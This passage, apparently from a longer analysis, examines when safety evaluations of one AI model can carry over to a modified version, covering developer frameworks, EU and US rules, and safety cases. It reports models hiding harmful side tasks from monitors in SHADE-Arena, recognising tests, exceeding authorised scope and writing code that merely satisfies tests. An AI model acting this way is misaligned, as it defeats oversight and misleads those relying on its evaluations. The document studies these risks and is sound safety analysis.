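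*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces Anthropic's problems in August and September 2025 to the software and machines that run its Claude models. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third sometimes made the software skip the most likely next word. The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic made it worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16%.

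Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test that checks only the final answer won't detect an error that the model corrects along the way. Small checks of live traffic could easily have missed the routing fault too. When it affected 0.8% of requests, a random sample of 100 had about a 45% chance of including none of them. Anthropic responded by planning more sensitive evaluations and by running them continuously on the systems that customers use. The faults reduced the quality of answers and caused no known safety failure, but similar faults could affect safety because the serving software also selects the words of a refusal one at a time.

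OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September 2026 and planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI Shelves New AI Model after Internal Safety Tests*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the new version because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Tests of the new version therefore changed OpenAI's decision, even though it had already released the predecessor.

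This does not establish that GPT-6.1 Astra was less safe than GPT-6 Astra. Showing that would require giving both versions the same tests and judging them by the same standard, and OpenAI may have become stricter during September. Nobody can say what the tests missed or whether they overstated the risk, because the public never used GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that holds back every version that fails cannot learn from experience how often a failing result is wrong, though it can learn this about passing results.

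## Which earlier results developers and regulators let carry over

No developer repeats every evaluation after every change. The largest developers each publish a *safety framework*, a policy that sets out which evaluations and safeguards a release requires and when old results stop counting. Several laws now contain rules on this too. Most of these rules name a trigger, such as a large gain in ability, and let the old results stand until a change sets it off. A developer that chooses a trigger also adopts a bridging premise, that changes too small to set it off are too small to matter.

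### Triggers based on computing power

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in *effective compute*, which combines the computing power spent on training with improvements in how efficiently the training uses it. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives an example in which three times the computing power and three times the efficiency make a ninefold rise. The 2023 policy also required tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning or better tools.

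A model could still pass one test and become dangerous before the next. Anthropic therefore planned a sixfold *safety buffer*, meaning that a model that passed should need at least six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. The next test would come earlier, when effective compute had grown fourfold. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, it takes about seven and a half months to grow fourfold and almost ten to grow sixfold, which leaves about two months to act on a bad result.

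The scheme works only if abilities grow smoothly enough with effective compute for a test to show how far a model is from being dangerous. Anthropic could not establish this. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) records that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not predict one with confidence using its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. It thought the risk minimal because abilities were then improving smoothly, but the buffer already depended on that assumption. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure but kept the fourfold trigger.

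OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, had a similar trigger at a twofold increase. The version of GPT-4o that became malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code would not have reached either threshold, because fine-tuning uses very little computing power compared with the original training.

### Triggers based on ability

Anthropic's policy has had no numerical trigger for new evaluation since version 3, of February 2026. Under version 3.4, in force since July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not for each release, and each report covers all the models it offers to the public. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it decides that the risks of a model used only inside the company significantly exceed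 those of the analysed models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Similar models can share an analysis if Anthropic justifies grouping them.

If A and B were Claude models, the analysis of A would cover B unless B was significantly more capable. Anthropic itself decides whether B is. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but doesn't assess whether its judgements were right.

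Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before first releasing it to outside users, though it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google believes that the gain could materially undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks. To check for such a gain, staff compare the new version's size, origin and general benchmark scores with those of the earlier one. To judge whether the gain could undermine those reasons, they may run short automated versions of the dangerous-capability tests.

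Google compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, not with the last one it released. If five successive versions each improve by 10%, no single step looks large, but the fifth is 61% better than the version Google assessed. A rule that compared each version only with the one before it could miss the total improvement.

Google also sets alert thresholds below its dangerous levels as a safety buffer, but it hasn't published the size of that buffer. The alerts should warn the company if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. If a model sets off an alert but still seems far from the dangerous level, Google may move the threshold. Sometimes that will be right, because the threshold was too cautious. But a less careful company could move it whenever an alert got in the way of a release. Popper distrusted this kind of revision, which only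 saves a claim from a test.

Watching for gains in ability makes sense as long as a model has no dangerous ability to misuse. Google therefore accepts the risks of any model that stays below all of Google's capability levels, without examining how the model tends to behave. To apply earlier results to a modified model, the developer then needs only the modest assumption that the modification has not added a dangerous ability, and a short test can provide some evidence for that.

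Once a model has a dangerous capability, safety depends on its safeguards and behaviour, and either can get worse while general benchmark scores stay the same. Google assesses the remaining risk of models that have reached its capability levels, but its two conditions for reassessing a later version both require gains in capability. A version that was equally capable but easier to misuse would not meet them.

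OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires evaluation in a wider range of cases. It covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. These can include an unchanged model under new conditions, for instance if OpenAI starts letting customers fine-tune it and the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. They also include small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability, though someone has to test an update to discover such a gain.

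In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting this framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds (*OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, The Free Press Journal). By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release. It had also held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

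These reviews address a change of setting, even if the weights stay the same. In the research stage, OpenAI keeps the model in sealed computing environments and trains it without live internet access. A good record there is partly due to these restrictions, as well as to the model's own behavior. The restrictions don't carry over to an office where the model can use tools, so OpenAI examines the model and its safeguards together at each stage.

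### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The reference is normally a model that has been through the Code's full assessment, and the company must know its design and behaviour well. There are three conditions:

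1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On light benchmarks for the relevant abilities, the new model scores no higher than the reference, apart from differences too small to raise the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk, and has no other good reason to think that the risk is higher.

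A model that qualifies doesn't need the independent evaluators the Code otherwise requires. The third condition makes this rule stricter than one based only on ability, because a weaker filter or a new tool can disqualify the model. But the company only has to consider differences it knows about or could foresee. Before April 2025, OpenAI knew of no reason to expect that several apparently good changes would together make GPT-4o flatter its users.

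A signatory must also update its report on a model if it has reason to think its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because further training or new tools have materially changed what the model can do. If the signatory made the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. Google's second condition closely resembles this rule. Signatories must also generally report on their most capable models at least every six months, which would catch a slow accumulation of small changes.

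Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a model provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This threshold keeps small businesses from having to assess a giant model just because they fine-tuned it, but it is a poor guide to safety. The small models that Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned became markedly more willing to fulfil unsafe requests after a few passes through ordinary question sets.

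California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, and the largest developers' reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but it requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it identifies one. Outsiders can therefore see and criticise the bridging premise a company uses, but a company could choose a weak premise and still comply. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows the Californian law and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

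OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit the Californian law and the European Code. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, so the legal documents don't replace the company's own judgement about which changes matter.

### How other industries treat a changed product

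IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdown equipment, is much stricter. Engineers may count a component as "proven in use" only if the evidence comes from one specific configuration and the component worked under conditions the same as the new ones or very close to them. If the conditions differ, they have to analyse the difference and test for its effects. The navigation unit that Ariane 5 inherited from Ariane 4 had worked well, but it would have failed this requirement.

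Under such a rule, the developer could use A's record only as evidence about A. The rule would still assume that the same system keeps its failure rate under the same conditions, which Norton would accept for ordinary software. Even this condition is hard to satisfy for an AI assistant, because companies keep changing the software that runs their models and the public keeps finding new uses for them. If the rule were read strictly, A's record would stop counting as evidence even about A within weeks.

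American rules for medical devices let more earlier results carry over. A manufacturer can sell most moderate-risk devices after showing the Food and Drug Administration that they are *substantially equivalent* to a device already on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the older one. If it works differently, the differences must raise no new kinds of safety question, and the manufacturer must provide data showing that it is as safe and effective.

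A medical device approved by comparison with an earlier one can then serve as the standard for the next. Each comparison may be sound, yet the tenth device may have little in common with the first. The DePuy ASR hip implant reached the American market by comparison with older implants, without a clinical trial of its own, and its maker recalled it in 2010.

After changing its own device, a manufacturer needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since late 2022, there has been an exception for changes that follow a *predetermined change control plan*, which the manufacturer can ask the regulator to approve along with the original device. The plan lists the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, which results it must achieve, and how the changes could affect the device's risks and benefits. To guard against the drift just described,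 Congress lets other manufacturers compare their devices only with the version that the regulator examined, not with versions changed later under the plan.

Our developer could write a plan of this kind before B's month of training. It might allow training on mathematics only, and require B to answer 10,000 fresh requests with no more than four failures. The developer would have to set this limit before seeing B's results, so that it couldn't relax it to suit them. The plan relies on Mayo's premise that the chosen tests would reveal the harm such a change might do. That premise is easier to defend for a program that looks for tumours in X-rays, which has one task and fairly few ways to go wrong, than for an assistant that people can ask anything.

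The rules would give our developer very different instructions about B:

| Rule | Does B need a new evaluation? | Assumption if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Only after a fourfold rise in effective compute or three months | Abilities grow smoothly with effective compute |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A new public risk analysis before the next regular report only if B is significantly more capable | Models of similar ability pose similar risks |
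| Google, version 3.1 | A quick check, and a full assessment if B is materially more capable in a way that matters | The quick check would reveal any important gain |
| OpenAI, 2025 text | If B could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | Staff can foresee which updates bring large gains |
| EU Code | At least light benchmarks, and an updated report before release if B has changed materially | Any difference that raises the risk is known, foreseeable or visible in the benchmarks |
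| IEC 61508 | Yes | None, because A's past use doesn't count for B |
| US device rules | Yes if the training could significantly affect safety, unless B passes the tests in an approved plan | The planned tests would reveal the harm |

### Updating a safety case

These rules mostly determine whether to evaluate again. A *safety case* can help determine which parts of the evaluation to repeat. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants. Google uses them for models that reach its critical levels, and OpenAI has introduced them into its release process.

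Suppose that the top claim in A's safety case is that A fails on at most 1 request in 10,000. It rests on three supporting claims:

1. The model drafts at most 10 harmful answers in every 10,000.
2. The filter stops at least 90% of them.
3. Real requests resemble the test requests.

Under each claim, the developer lists the evidence for it and whatever that evidence takes for granted.

If the developer replaces only the filter, the evidence for the first claim still holds, because the model writes its drafts before they reach the filter. Staff need to retest the filter and then work out the top claim again. If the developer retrains the model, the first and second claims both need new evidence. The second needs it even though the filter is unchanged, because the filter may stop a smaller share of B's harmful drafts, as in the earlier example. The third claim can stand as long as the users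 stay the same.

A reviewer can trace these effects only through dependencies that someone has documented. If A's safety case describes the filter's success rate as a property of the filter alone, the staff will find no reason in it to retest the filter after retraining the model. Before anyone has a new version to defend, a safety case's author can reduce this risk by listing the events that would undermine each claim.

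Anthropic tried this in 2025, in a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage important work and so contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The report lists the claims on which the conclusion depends, along with events that would invalidate them for a later model. Four examples are:

| Claim | Event that would invalidate it |
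|---|---|
| Ordinary security makes it hard for a model to steal its own weights | A model that is not much more capable turns out to be able to do it |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | A credible report that a government using Claude relies on any language model in this way |
| No other major AI developer uses Claude on a large scale | Credible information that one does, if Anthropic can't or doesn't stop it |
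| Progress is gradual | A new model has at least five times as much reinforcement learning, or gains from its initial training equal to a fivefold rise in computing power |

Two of these events concern the users rather than the model, so the argument could expire even if the weights, tools and safeguards stayed the same.

The condition in the last row is meant to detect sudden progress, but it measures the change from the previous covered model that Anthropic had put into significant use, so it would miss fast progress spread over several models. Three successive models could each use four times as much computing power as the one before without triggering it, although the third would have used 64 times as much as Opus 4. Google's comparison with the last fully assessed version would not have this gap. Anthropic's other conditions might stop such a series of models, and one of them requires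 an alignment audit, a check for harmful goals and behaviour, on every new model in wide use.

### The case of Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, less than three months after Opus 4. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), then in force, required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from later training. The pilot report went further and assessed whether the whole argument about Opus 4's sabotage risk also applied to Opus 4.1.

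Before release, Anthropic gave Opus 4.1 what the company called a lightweight alignment audit. In one part, an AI auditor probed the new model for bad behaviour. The audit also included published tests of whether agents turn against the people they work for, and SHADE-Arena, in which an agent does an ordinary job while trying to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.1's SHADE-Arena results were no more concerning than Opus 4's.

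Anthropic thought this was enough because it had built Opus 4.1 in a way that should leave most of its behaviour similar. Fraser and colleagues found that two runs of the same fine-tuning could produce noticeably different models, so similar construction would have been weak support by itself. But Anthropic also had fresh results from Opus 4.1, and a short test can be enough when there is a strong reason to expect no deterioration. Outsiders can't easily judge how strong that reason was, because the public report gives few details of how Anthropic built Opus 4.1.

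Anthropic didn't extend the argument to the next two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, because both had become better at recognising when they were being tested. For Sonnet 4.5, it also cited additional capabilities. A trigger based on general ability might have missed the better test recognition, even though nearly every other result about a model's behaviour is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests.

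All three models were already on the market when Anthropic finished the report in October, so Anthropic didn't use it to decide whether to release them. Anthropic was also not yet relying on it to comply with its policy. The report is a worked example of how a developer could make a release decision. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed it.

The argument about Opus 4 itself relied partly on its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. People had used Sonnet 3.7 widely, and researchers had spent at least several person-years looking for harmful aims in it without finding any sign of a viable attempt at sabotage. Anthropic also reports that its past models' behavior after release did not differ importantly from their behavior in testing. Lesser problems that appeared in use, such as writing code that merely satisfies a test, had generally appeared during pre-release testing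 too.

The second observation is more useful for later models because it is evidence about Anthropic's tests, and under Mayo's standard such evidence carries over more easily than results about one model. However, the two models differed in a way that happened to make Opus 4 easier to catch. In SHADE-Arena, Opus 4 could never avoid mentioning its secret task when it was able to reason at length before acting, whereas Sonnet 3.7 could sometimes keep quiet.

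### Arguing from earlier models in 2026

Anthropic has kept using this kind of argument for much stronger models. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) and its April risk update on Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) both have a section on experience with prior models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, with a short section on the other models.

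One claim in the August report is that the covered models are very unlikely to have severe harmful tendencies that run through all their behaviour and that nobody has noticed. Four arguments support it:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such tendencies are unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that they are somewhat unlikely.
- The processes used to train these models are somewhat unlikely to have produced them.
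- The alignment assessment of these models makes them unlikely.

According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, the first argument assumes that earlier, less capable models behave like the new ones because Anthropic trained them in similar ways. Li and colleagues' comparison of successive releases gives this assumption some support, but it also includes a steep rise in misconduct from one GPT version to a later one. Anthropic itself lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

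The overall conclusion, "very unlikely", is stronger than any of the four arguments supports alone. That can be reasonable if the arguments are independent. If the probability of hidden tendencies starts at 50% and each argument multiplies the odds against them by four, the four together lower it to about 0.4%. But if there is a 5% chance that all four rest on the same mistake and provide no evidence, the probability is about 3%, nearly all of it from the possible shared mistake. The first and last arguments could share one, because a model that deceived its testers would make its own assessment unreliable and, once it had successors, the record of earlier models too.

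By August, Anthropic was less sure of its assessment of Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), by Axios, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". This is a problem for any trigger based on gains in ability. If Model 2 and its successor both get full marks, the test will show no gain, however much the successor has improved. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 outside the company.

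### What full retesting costs

Frequent retesting can make the tests worse. Anthropic's first policy required it to evaluate its models every three months. It once finished three days late because its staff wanted to improve their methods for drawing out the model's abilities. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months because it had found that the shorter deadline pushed teams to evaluate often rather than thoroughly.

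Delay also has a cost for users, if the new version is better. Assume that our developer is 95% sure that B is the good version, which would prevent 90 failures a day, and 5% sure that it is the bad one, which would add 900. B will be in use for 60 days before another version replaces it, and a full test would show for certain which kind B is. The average number of failures prevented, compared with keeping A, is then:

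| What the developer does | Failures prevented over 60 days |
|---|---|
| Releases B now and never notices if it is bad | 2,430 |
| Releases B now and restores A after 3 days if B is bad | 4,995 |
| Tests B for 7 days and releases it only if it is good | 4,532 |
| Tests B for 30 days and releases it only if it is good | 2,565 |

In the first row, B on average prevents 0.95 × 90 × 60 = 5,130 failures and causes 0.05 × 900 × 60 = 2,700. In the third, B can prevent failures on only 53 days, but a bad B is never released. A week of testing is well worth the delay if nobody would notice a bad release. If the developer could notice and withdraw one within three days, releasing first would be slightly better, unless the test took less than about a day and a half.

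This comparison suits failures that are common enough to notice and mild enough to tolerate for three days. It doesn't suit failures such as helping somebody make a nerve agent or breaking into another company's computers, because restoring A would not undo the harm. The developer has to find these flaws before release. The safety frameworks concentrate on such harms, so developers can't defend a weak trigger by saying they can withdraw a bad version quickly.

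Waiting also costs developers money, and by late 2026 some were accepting the expense. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers could use a newly trained model to help develop later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays" and called for mandatory testing by government agencies or other outsiders. The company that pays for the delay would then no longer decide alone what to retest.

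A short test of B is a compromise that takes less work, but its value depends on what the developer already knows about the change. By the earlier bounds, 100 clean passes are reassuring when the developer understands the change well, such as a new filter around the same model. After a month of training with unpredictable effects, B could pass all 100 tests and still be many times worse than A.
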